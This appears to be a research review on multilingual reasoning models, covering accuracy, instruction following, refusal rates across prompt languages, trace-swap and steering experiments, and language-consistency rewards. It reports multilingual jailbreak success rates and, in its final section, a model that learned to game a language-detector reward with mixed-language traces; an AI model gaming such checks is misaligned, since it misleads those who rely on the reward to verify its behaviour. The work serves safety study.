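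Barua and colleagues found that models were much less accurate on AIME in languages where their responses used more tokens. The correlation was −0.82 for a model fine-tuned on English traces and −0.92 for models fine-tuned on translated ones. When length was measured in bytes, which don't depend on how a model splits words, the correlations shrank to −0.16 and −0.36. The strong correlation therefore seems to arise partly because models split lower-resource languages into more tokens, rather than because they write much more in them. Byte counts also depend on the script, since a Thai letter takes up three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes up one.

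Traces in other languages aren't always longer. In one example from Jinnai, a model trained to reason in Japanese solved a biology question with a much shorter trace than the original Qwen3 model, which also got it right.

This explanation is easy to test, because a higher limit should remove the difference. If it is correct, the failed answers should also be missing or cut off, rather than complete but containing a forbidden comma.

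### Long traces and distant instructions

A long trace could weaken compliance even if the model never reaches the limit, because it puts thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* by testing 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three verifiable constraints. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.7% of its responses.

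In the three models that Fu and colleagues examined in detail, compliance fell as traces got longer. Problem difficulty could explain this, since harder problems led to both longer traces and more broken constraints. To test the effect of length directly, they forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to finish its trace. The model met fewer constraints on grade-school problems as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight.

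They also trained the same model with different limits on response length. When they raised the limit from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, average accuracy on separate mathematics tests rose from 28.7% to 39.8%, while the share of MathIF responses that met every constraint fell from 19.1% to 14.3%. However, compliance was slightly higher at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000.

Another experiment suggests that distance from the constraints matters more than the length of the trace. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the constraints. Although this made the trace longer, Qwen3-32B met every constraint in 59.3% of responses, up from 43.8%. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The repetition may have worked simply as a second reminder, but either way the model could follow many of the rules it had been breaking.

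*When Thinking Fails* also found that reasoning reduces compliance. Li and colleagues asked 14 models to think step by step before answering, and 13 did worse on IFEval than when they answered directly. The losses ranged from 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16 for Llama 3 8B. But the length of a model's reasoning had almost no correlation with how much its compliance changed. On IFEval, the coefficients ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, and most were close to zero.

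The two studies may disagree because they cover different kinds of reasoning. Most of the models in *When Thinking Fails* were ordinary chat models prompted to think, and IFEval has no hard mathematics problems that require thousands of tokens. Distance might matter only in very long traces. If so, the extra tokens a lower-resource language needs would do little harm on short writing tasks and more on difficult problems.

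### Too little attention, or too much?

Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it generates a new one. To test whether reasoning draws attention away from the instructions, Li and colleagues calculated the average weight on the constraints at each step t of the answer:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_{t,j}$$

Here C is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and a is the attention weight on token j, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. In most cases, this average was lower when the model reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell further on prompts where reasoning reduced compliance than on prompts where reasoning improved compliance.

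Some of this drop in attention is arithmetic. The weights on all earlier tokens add up to one, so adding a reasoning trace tends to lower the average weight on the constraints even if the model still uses them. That can't easily explain why the drop differed between prompts where reasoning helped and prompts where it hurt, unless their traces also differed in length. But this difference is a correlation, so it doesn't show that lower attention caused the failures.

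A later study, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern, in which following instructions interfered with solving the problem. It took problems a model had already solved, turned features of the correct answer, such as its length or a word it contained, into explicit constraints, and asked the model to solve the problems again. Although its original answers had met these constraints, the model often got the problems wrong. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 85% of the multi-step factual questions it had previously answered correctly.

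In seven models working on mathematics, attention to the constraints was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, especially near the end. Qi and colleagues adjusted their measure for the constraints' share of the text, so the difference in length between prompts and traces is less of a problem than in the earlier study.

"Failed" in this study means that the model got the problem wrong, not that it broke a constraint. In a related test with required keywords, models met more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had previously solved. The two attention studies are therefore compatible, because a model may break a rule when it pays too little attention to it and may be distracted from the task when it pays too much. This fits Fu and colleagues' repetition experiment, in which compliance rose and accuracy fell. But the result counts against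 the idea that more attention to the constraints is always better.

None of these studies varied the reasoning language. A follow-up experiment could repeat the constraints at the end of both English and Swahili traces. If Swahili reasoning weakens compliance mainly by increasing the distance between the instructions and the answer, the repetition should help more after Swahili traces and narrow the compliance gap between the two languages.

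### When the task is solved but a rule is broken

Models often solve a problem without following all of its rules. In four of the smaller models that Fu and colleagues tested, most correct responses broke at least one rule.

Missing checks and distant instructions are the most likely to make a model solve the task but break the rule, because neither prevents it from finding the right answer. Misreading can also have this effect if the model loses only the rule, but then reasoning in English wouldn't necessarily help. Weaker reasoning would usually spoil the solution too, unless the rule is harder than the task, such as a strict word count on an easy question. Running out of tokens normally prevents both a solution and compliance, although the solution may already be in the trace.

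A model can break a rule about the answer language simply because the language of its reasoning trace carries over into the answer. When Tam and colleagues gave their 8B model English problems with a Chinese prefill, it answered in Chinese 71% of the time and in English less than 1% of the time. It still solved 68% of the problems, so a user who expected English would have received many correct solutions in the wrong language.

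Compliance can drop even without a prefill. Shafique and Marchisio let models choose their reasoning language and specified only the language of the answer. On the hardest problems, a 7B model trained on R1's outputs fell below 90% compliance in six of eight languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model from Microsoft, did so in seven. The non-reasoning models they tested had no such breakdown in any of the eight.

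## Do refusals change with the reasoning language?

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a lower-resource language. Researchers know much less about what happens when only the reasoning language changes. In the one published experiment that seems to have isolated this effect, the average rate of harmful answers changed by at most one percentage point in six of seven languages. This is limited evidence that refusals are stable, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

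### The gap between prompt languages

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in lower-resource languages. In a 2023 study they cite, the success rate of harmful requests to GPT-4 reached 79% in lower-resource languages and stayed below 15% in high-resource ones. They attribute the gap partly to uneven pretraining data and a shortage of safety training examples written by native speakers.

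Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusal rates for three small chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili and Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell least, from 94.5% in high-resource languages to 70.3% in low-resource ones, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

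Some models show the opposite pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, in ten languages. GPT models often had their highest rate of harmful answers in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations had theirs in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The prompt language matters in most models, but lower-resource languages aren't always less safe.

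### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes it but doesn't refuse. The 2025 paper *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. According to Aziz and colleagues, the paper attributed this to weak understanding, which leaves the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests too similar.

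To test this, Aziz and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity h(x), a long list of numbers, at the end of each request x. They averaged it over harmful requests (H) and harmless ones (N) in ten high-resource languages, and used the difference to score new requests:

$$v=\frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_N\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)^{\top}v$$

A higher score s means the request looks more like the harmful ones. In most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one in the same language more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

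Artificially strengthening the signal restored many refusals, so for many requests the models already contained the information needed to refuse. Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to decide when to strengthen it. This raised the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, without changing the models' weights.

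Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic. They calculated how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Writing r for the difference between the two averages in each language, the measure is

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}\,r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}\,r_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%$$

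The share was below 10% in nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%.

The two findings conflict in places but are partly compatible, since a small average difference can still separate harmful from harmless requests if scores within each group vary little. In one Qwen2.5 model, the retained share for directly translated requests was slightly negative in Amharic and Swahili, so harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. Aziz and colleagues found clear separation in those languages in the Qwen2.5 model they tested. The teams used different requests and different reference languages, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

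### Changing only the trace

An early experiment suggested that reasoning in English might make a model's answers safer. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to think in English and then reply in the user's language. This cut unsafe answers to non-English requests by 42%, and in Russian the rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7%. But that version of ChatGPT wrote no separate reasoning trace, so nobody could check whether it had thought in English or whether the extra instruction had simply made it more careful.

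Tam and colleagues changed the trace itself. They gave the four models from their mathematics experiment translations of the 2,000 prompts in their safety test, with the same two kinds of prefill. The table shows the average attack success rate across the models.

| Prompt language | English prefill | Prefill in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% |
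| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Across all seven languages, the toxicity rate averaged 7.2% with English reasoning traces and 7.9% with traces in the prompt's language. Without Russian, both averages are 6.5%. These averages don't support Tam and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning in languages other than English and Chinese reduces toxicity.

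The claim rests mainly on QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Reasoning in English reportedly raised their rate of unsafe responses by 1 to 3.5 points in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish. But the average Spanish rate across all four models fell by a point. If both figures are right, English reasoning lowered the Spanish rate in the two smaller models by about 3 to 5.5 points on average, so in Spanish it made the smaller models safer and the larger ones less safe.

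With 2,000 prompts, the Russian difference is too large to be chance. It could still come from one model, since an 18-point change in one and none in the other three would give the same average. Tam and colleagues don't publish the rates for each model or explain how they judged answers harmful. They also report no rates for English requests, so the experiment can't show whether a Swahili trace would weaken a refusal that is reliable in English.

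### Are the low Swahili rates refusals?

These models gave less than a third as many harmful answers in Swahili as in Spanish, although research on prompt language would predict more. One possible reason is that they refused more often in Swahili. Another is that many of their Swahili answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

The attack success rate A can't distinguish between these. It is the product of two quantities:

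$$A=u\times h$$

Here u is the share of answers that are usable, meaning coherent and relevant to the request, and h is the share of usable answers that are harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of answers to Swahili requests are usable after an English trace and 30% after a Swahili one. The measured attack success rates of 3.5% and 3.6% would mean that 5.8% of usable answers were harmful with English traces and 12% with Swahili ones. Refusals would be much less reliable with Swahili traces, even though the attack success rates are almost the same.

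Some usable answers were probably lost. Switching from English to Swahili traces had cut the same models' average accuracy in mathematics by more than half, and the smallest model's from 37.0% to 3.8%. But solving a mathematics problem takes more than coherence, so u probably fell less than accuracy did.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) audited answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% of the harmless answers were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of language difficulties or failed to produce anything that fitted the request.

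One of their results in Swahili shows that a low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. Before answering, each model had to decide whether to fetch a web page for the request. Llama 3.2 3B chose to fetch one for 64.2% of harmful requests in English and 98.0% in Swahili, so it turned away far fewer in Swahili. Yet the share of its subsequent answers that were harmful fell from 40.0% to 10.8%, because the model was worse at helping with harmful requests in Swahili, even though it was more willing to try.

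Scoring can add to the problem. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) scores the harmfulness of answers that were not refusals. On one set of requests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 73 out of 100 in English and 51 in other languages. A 768-token limit cut off more of the non-English answers, which can only make them look less harmful.

In stronger models, harmless answers are more likely to be real refusals. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok's safe answers came from failing to understand the request, and found this in only 2.2% of cases. In the four closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested, harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to an average of 60.7% in four lower-resource languages. Among the models in the prefill experiment, QwQ-32B still solved 55.6% of Swahili mathematics problems with Swahili traces, so many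 of its harmless answers could be refusals. The smallest model's harmless answers probably include a lot of nonsense.

A low rate of harmful answers in Swahili isn't typical of reasoning models either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, found that Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 62.86% of Swahili requests on a different test set, compared with 11.75% in English. The Swahili rate is so far above the 3.5% in the prefill experiment that the choice of model, requests and scoring must matter more than the language of the trace.

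### A safe trace can precede a harmful answer

Reasoning models usually write English traces even for requests in other languages, but they give more harmful answers to those requests than to English ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues considered two explanations. A request in Nepali might lead to a less careful English trace than the same request in English, or the trace might be equally careful but have less influence on the answer.

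They separated these by swapping reasoning traces. They gave the model the English version of a harmful request and saved its trace. They then gave it the Nepali version, supplied the saved trace instead of letting it write its own, and had it write the answer. The table shows the attack success rate before and after the swap.

| Request language | Qwen3-8B, own trace | Qwen3-8B, swapped trace | Gemma 4 12B, own trace | Gemma 4 12B, swapped trace |
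|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |

The average rate of harmful answers across the six languages fell by only 0.06 percentage points for Qwen3 and 0.42 for Gemma. With 315 requests per language, Qwen3 went from 304 harmful answers to 303 in total, and Gemma from 159 to 151. These are net changes, so more individual answers may have flipped in each direction.

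With the same set of traces, Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 11.75% of the requests in English and 27.94% in Nepali. Differences between the traces therefore explain very little of this gap. Something about the language of the request or the answer caused it after the trace was complete.

Nawal and colleagues found some evidence that the answer language alone affects how often models give harmful answers. They kept the request in English and told four closed models to answer either in English or in another language. The share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% in English to 57.4% in the other languages, mainly because of answers in Chinese and Hindi.

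The swap mostly replaced one English trace with another, so it doesn't test the effect of the reasoning language. A Nepali trace might influence a Nepali answer more than an English trace does, or the model might reason so poorly in Nepali that it misses the danger. Repeating the swap with good Nepali translations of the English traces would change only the language.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also counted how often a safe trace led to a harmful answer. On one set of requests, this never happened with Qwen3 in English or Chinese, but it did in 8.89% of cases in Bengali and 13.97% in Nepali. The Nepali figure matches 44 out of 315 requests, but the attack success rates on that set match a total of 520, so the figure may cover only part of the set. Gemma's highest rate on the same requests was 1.73%, in Bengali.

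On the requests used for the swap, the rate for Qwen3 in Nepali was lower, at 6.67%. These cases, in which a harmful answer followed a safe trace, made up about a quarter of its harmful answers in Nepali, and the share across all six languages was similar. Most of Qwen3's harmful answers therefore followed traces that weren't safe. For Gemma, more than half followed a safe trace.

### How much does the answer draw on the trace?

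To find out whether models use their traces less when answering in other languages, Zhang, Yu and colleagues defined a think gap score. The score is based on how much of the attention mechanism's output comes from the trace while the model writes its answer. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$R=\underset{i,\,\ell}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\lVert o^{\text{trace}}_{i,\ell}\rVert^{2}}{\lVert o^{\text{all}}_{i,\ell}\rVert^{2}},\qquad \text{TGS}=R_{\text{English}}-R_{\text{other}}$$

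where o is the output of attention at layer ℓ when the model predicts answer token i. The top of the fraction includes only the part that comes from the trace, and the bottom includes everything. The average covers every answer token and the later half of the model's layers. A positive score means that the trace contributes less to the answer in the other language than in English.

The score was highest in Nepali for Qwen3 and in Bengali for Gemma, the languages in which each model gave harmful answers most often. This is suggestive at best, because there were only six languages per model and the pattern among the rest was uneven. Cause and effect could also run the other way. A refusal may repeat points from the trace while a harmful answer departs from it, so more harmful answers would produce a higher score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues offer a proof that a positive score goes with weaker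 safety, but it assumes the point in question, that the safety information in the trace has less effect in the other language.

Better evidence comes from an intervention that temporarily disabled the parts of the network that mattered much more when a reasoning trace was present. This raised Qwen3's average attack success rate from 15.46% to 31.07%, whereas disabling the same number of random parts raised it only to 15.87%.

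### Rewarding agreement between trace and answer

To fix this, they train those parts of the network with reinforcement learning. A second model separately labels the trace and the answer as safe or unsafe, and the model being trained receives a reward when the two labels match. A harmful answer after a harmful trace earns the same reward as a refusal after a safe trace. The training used 700 harmful requests in six languages and no human-written example answers.

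Harmful answers became much rarer. Averaged over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, the rate fell from 12.94% to 1.90% for Qwen3 and from 7.70% to 1.03% for Gemma. The effect carried over to languages outside the training data, such as Swahili, where the rate fell from 62.86% to 1.27% for Qwen3 and from 8.25% to 3.49% for Gemma.

The results don't show that a weak link between trace and answer caused the harmful answers. In English, Qwen3 gave 37 harmful answers before training, and at most about one of them followed a safe trace. Strengthening the link could have fixed only that one, but training reduced the total to two. Training must therefore also have made the traces safer, even though it never rewarded safety directly.

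Updating randomly chosen parts of the network worked almost as well on harmful requests, lowering Qwen3's average to 1.90%, compared with 1.63% for the selected parts. But it also made Qwen3 refuse 52.0% of harmless requests, up from 4.4%, while updating the selected parts raised this rate to only 6.4%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues don't break these refusals down by language, so a user writing in Nepali might get more unnecessary refusals than the average suggests.

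### Models mostly decide before they reason

The trace may have little influence on refusal because the outcome is largely settled before the model writes it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this in four open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using its internal activity at the first token of the trace. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself was almost useless for prediction. The signal in the model's internal activity was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

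They also cut traces short at different points and sampled eight answers from each. If a share q of those answers are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 when refusing and answering are equally likely and 0 when every answer is the same. After only the first fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95% to 5% split would give. Traces did sometimes appear to change their mind later on, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was already almost certain.

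Turning off the reasoning trace left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. When thinking did change the outcome, it mostly reduced one kind of error, answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, while increasing the other. It made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

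Ri and colleagues' results could explain why prefills changed refusals so little, although they didn't vary the language. A prefill comes after the request, when the model's internal state already shows whether it is likely to refuse. The prompt language can affect all the processing up to that point, which fits the much larger differences between prompt languages. This explanation also fits the swap experiment, where changing the whole trace made almost no difference.

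This explanation doesn't rule out the reasoning language affecting borderline requests. In some models, up to 30% of requests changed outcome when thinking was turned on, and a prefill sits in the first fifth of the trace, the part that still has some influence. The reasoning language also shifted verdicts on moral dilemmas and launch decisions in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, where the models had no clear safety rule to follow.

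### Safety training with translated traces

The language of the traces could also matter during safety training. Developers can teach a reasoning model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples that contain a harmful request, a trace of reasoning about whether the rules allow it, and a refusal. If those traces are all in English, a model that normally reasons in Thai may refuse less reliably when it reasons in Thai.

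*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, January 2026), a five-week project, compared the options using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. The training data came from about 1,000 English examples. The table gives the average share of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

| Safety training | First test set | Second test set |
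|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English traces | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and traces | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Translating the requests brought most of the improvement. Translating the traces as well added 2.1 points on the first set and 1.0 on the second. Differences this small could easily disappear with another random seed, another judge or a better translation, and Al Sahili reports no repeated runs or human checks. Hindi didn't always follow the overall pattern.

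Al Sahili also found that the model trained on translated traces often did better than the English-only model on English requests. Training on the same safety reasoning in several languages might teach a more general rule, or the translations may just have given the model more examples to learn from.

There seems to be no larger controlled comparison of trace languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers far more languages, with harmful and harmless training requests in 60 of them, and improved safety outside English. Its method translates requests and adapts them to local cultures. This helps with the prompt-language gap but doesn't show which language the traces should be in.

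How reliably a model refuses harmful requests also depends on the source of the refusals it was trained on. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study that trained open-weight models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Leaving ambiguous refusals in the data raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 16.6 points, and filtering them out reduced that increase. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on a new language can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. A developer who teaches a model to reason in Swahili would therefore need to retest its refusals, even if every training example was a mathematics problem.

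## Can training make a model reason in the user's language and still follow instructions?

Training can probably make a model reason in the user's language and still follow instructions, though few studies have checked. It can make a model reason in that language almost every time. In the closest comparison so far, a model trained this way scored about two points lower on instruction following than a matching model trained to reason in English. Most other studies report only accuracy, usually in mathematics, which is weak evidence of whether the trained model still keeps to a word limit or a required format.

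### Two training routes

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked examples, each with a question, a reasoning trace in the target language and an answer. To get enough examples, Gurgurov and colleagues translated English data into German, French, Italian and Spanish, producing a dataset with over 2.5 million examples in each of the five languages, including English. In 3% to 4% of the examples, the translating model had copied its own instructions into the text, so the team had to cut out these passages or discard the example.

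Most of these reinforcement learning studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several responses to each question, the training software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If only correct answers earn points, the model tends to go back to reasoning in English. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning traces in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. On competition mathematics, 89% of the lines in its traces were then in the language of the question. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers cut this to 7%.

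### Adding a reward for the right language

To prevent this drift, developers add a language-consistency reward, which gives extra points for a trace in the desired language. Gurgurov and colleagues used

$$R=A+0.2\,\big(0.6\,s_{\text{trace}}+0.4\,s_{\text{answer}}\big)+0.1\,F+0.3\,P$$

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and each s is a detector's score for how clearly the text is in the target language. F scores the format, and P is a penalty for repetition, between −1 and 0.

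Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 60% of problems when it reasons in English and 50% when it reasons in German. It always answers in German, and its format and repetition scores don't change, so those terms can be left out. The average rewards are

$$\text{English trace: }0.60+0.2(0.4)=0.68\qquad\text{German trace: }0.50+0.2(0.6+0.4)=0.70$$

Training would favor German reasoning even though it lowers accuracy by 10 points. With these weights, a German trace gets an extra 0.12, which outweighs any accuracy loss below 12 points.

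Wang, Liu and colleagues give the language bonus only for correct answers. A response in the right format and without repetition earns 0.1 if it is wrong, 1 if it is correct, and 1.1 if enough of its lines are also in the target language. In the same example, English traces would earn 0.64 on average and German ones 0.60, so training would favor English until German accuracy reached 54%.

They also raise the language requirement gradually. At first, 10% of the lines have to be in the target language. Whenever at least 90% of the correct, properly formatted responses meet the requirement, they raise it by 10 percentage points, up to 95%. The table compares this method with simpler ones on competition mathematics, with results averaged over the five languages.

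| Training of the 8B model | Accuracy | Lines in the target language | Correct, with at least 90% of lines in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 25.0% | 88.9% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for correct answers | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for correct answers and language | 31.8% | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| Gradually rising language requirement | 38.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% |

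The ordinary language reward lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and the gradual version lowered it by less than 2. The gradual version also started from different examples, with only 30% of their lines in the target language, so the schedule may not explain the whole improvement. But when the team kept the rest of the method and rewarded every extra line in the target language from the start, accuracy was only slightly better than with the ordinary reward. They tested only mathematics, so the effect on instruction following is unknown.

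### German, French, Italian and Spanish

Gurgurov and colleagues first fine-tuned two small models on the translated traces, then trained them with reinforcement learning using the reward above. The table shows average accuracy on six tests before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning.

| Language | SmolLM3-3B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5% → 55.8% → 63.7% | 59.9% → 42.6% → 60.7% |
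| Italian | 64.9% → 64.6% → 70.2% | 63.3% → 44.2% → 64.7% |
| Spanish | 66.0% → 62.5% → 63.0% | 69.9% → 51.7% → 57.6% |
| French | 64.5% → 60.9% → 61.8% | 67.9% → 45.4% → 58.7% |

The original models reasoned only in English, but after both stages they reasoned entirely in the target language. Accuracy recovered fully in German and Italian but not in Spanish or French, where OpenThinker3 remained 9 to 12 points below its starting level.

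Even the German and Italian results don't show that changing the reasoning language did no harm. The final models had received more training than the originals, and fine-tuning on the English version of the same data raised SmolLM3's English average from 74.3% to 77.0%. A fairer comparison would give an English-reasoning model both stages of training. None of the six tests measured instruction following, although the training data included nearly 39,000 examples from a collection of instruction-following and chat data.

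### Reasoning in Japanese

Jinnai found that a language reward works only with a suitable starting model. CAT-Thinking was built on Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra pretraining in Japanese. After brief fine-tuning and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, it reasoned in Japanese. The same procedure had almost no effect on the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the number was still 6 after 15,000. In all of these cases, the task itself asked for output in Japanese.

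CAT-Thinking was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests of mathematics, science and coding, but trailed them on the Japanese versions of GPQA and *PolyMath*. It also did worse than Swallow on tests of Japanese everyday morality (86.7% against 88.3%) and cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%). Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics, coding and logic weakened its social judgement, since it also did worse on moral questions translated from English.

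On the biology question from an earlier section, CAT-Thinking's trace had 1,646 characters and Qwen3's had 11,963. Jinnai attributes the difference to training that penalized responses longer than 4,096 tokens, so this single example doesn't show that reasoning in Japanese is naturally shorter. Jinnai also concludes that keeping a model reasoning in a language distant from English seems to require continued pressure from training, but gives no figures for how quickly the model reverts without it.

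CAT-Thinking has no instruction-following score. A second version, trained to use software tools, had trouble producing tool calls in the required format while reasoning in Japanese. After Jinnai added 5,000 examples of correct calls, this version scored 19.6% on a Japanese customer-service test, compared with 16.8% for Qwen3. The score is for whole tasks, so it doesn't show how many format errors remained.

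### Gains in mathematics, losses in medicine

In *Budget Alignment*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) used only 817 reasoning traces to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They then used reinforcement learning on translated mathematics problems, with rewards of 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.2 for the right reasoning language and 0.2 for the format. Fine-tuning alone raised language consistency to about 99% to 100% in French and Spanish, and to about 90% in Japanese.

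On AIME, the two stages together raised single-attempt accuracy from 4.4% to 17.9% in Japanese and from 22.2% to 27.3% in French. Accuracy fell in Spanish, where the original model had done well by reasoning in English. In medicine, the reinforcement learning stage reduced the share of questions answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, from 70.1% to 46.6% in French and from 86.6% to 76.6% in Spanish. The medical scores probably fell because all the rewarded problems were mathematical.

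The same ten-attempt measure makes the largest reported gains hard to interpret. In French college mathematics, the score rose from 76% to 98%. But these are normally multiple-choice questions with four options, and random guessing would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time:

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10}\approx 0.94$$

The trained model may simply have given more varied answers.

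Averaging the original model's weights with those of the three fine-tuned models recovered much of the loss in medicine, and Chen and colleagues recommend this for reliable reasoning in all three languages. By contrast, when Mofakhami and colleagues merged models trained on different languages, the merged model kept its accuracy but reasoned entirely in English. *Budget Alignment* uses "following" to mean language consistency and didn't test whether the models obeyed any other instructions.

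### The same reasoning in a different language

Training sets in different languages often contain different reasoning. To avoid this, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, took correct English solutions to about 7,200 grade-school problems and prepared three versions of each: the original, a full translation, and English with key terms in the target language. All three had the same steps, equations and final answer, and the question was always in the target language. They trained a separate copy of the same base model on each version. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on medium-difficulty *PolyMath* problems.

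| Language of the question | English traces | Translated traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 35.2% | 25.6% | 40.8% |
| Chinese | 44.4% | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| German | 32.0% | 32.4% | 34.8% |

Five comparisons across the two difficulty levels showed a clear difference, and the translated traces scored 6.0 to 15.2 points lower in all five. None of the German comparisons showed a clear difference. Neither did any for the other model, Gemma 3 4B, but it solved so few of the medium problems that a difference would have been hard to detect. There were 36 comparisons with no correction for their number, so one or two clear differences could have arisen by chance, but five in the same direction probably did not.

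Length doesn't seem to explain the losses. Translation lengthened the German traces by 23% for Qwen3 without reducing accuracy, but lengthened the Chinese ones by only 6%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of training on Korean text from the effect of reasoning in Korean afterwards, because models trained on translated traces wrote mostly in the target language, while those trained on English traces wrote almost entirely in English. The models had no prior instruction training, and the team measured only accuracy and the language of the output. If some models left out the expected answer marker more often than others, the checker could have counted their correct solutions as wrong, as happened with the Greek models.

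### Gaming the language detector

A language-consistency reward relies on software to identify the language of a trace, and a model can learn to pass this check while doing much of its reasoning in another language. Wang, Liu and colleagues found this when they reproduced M-Thinker, which uses two relevant rewards. One requires a detector to classify the whole response as being in the target language. For the other, a stronger model scores how well the reasoning in the trace matches the reasoning in an English trace.

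The first reward requires only enough text in the target language for the detector to return the right label. The second favors the reasoning patterns the model already handles best, which are in English and Chinese. The model learned to earn both rewards with low-quality traces that were nominally in the target language but had English and Chinese words throughout.

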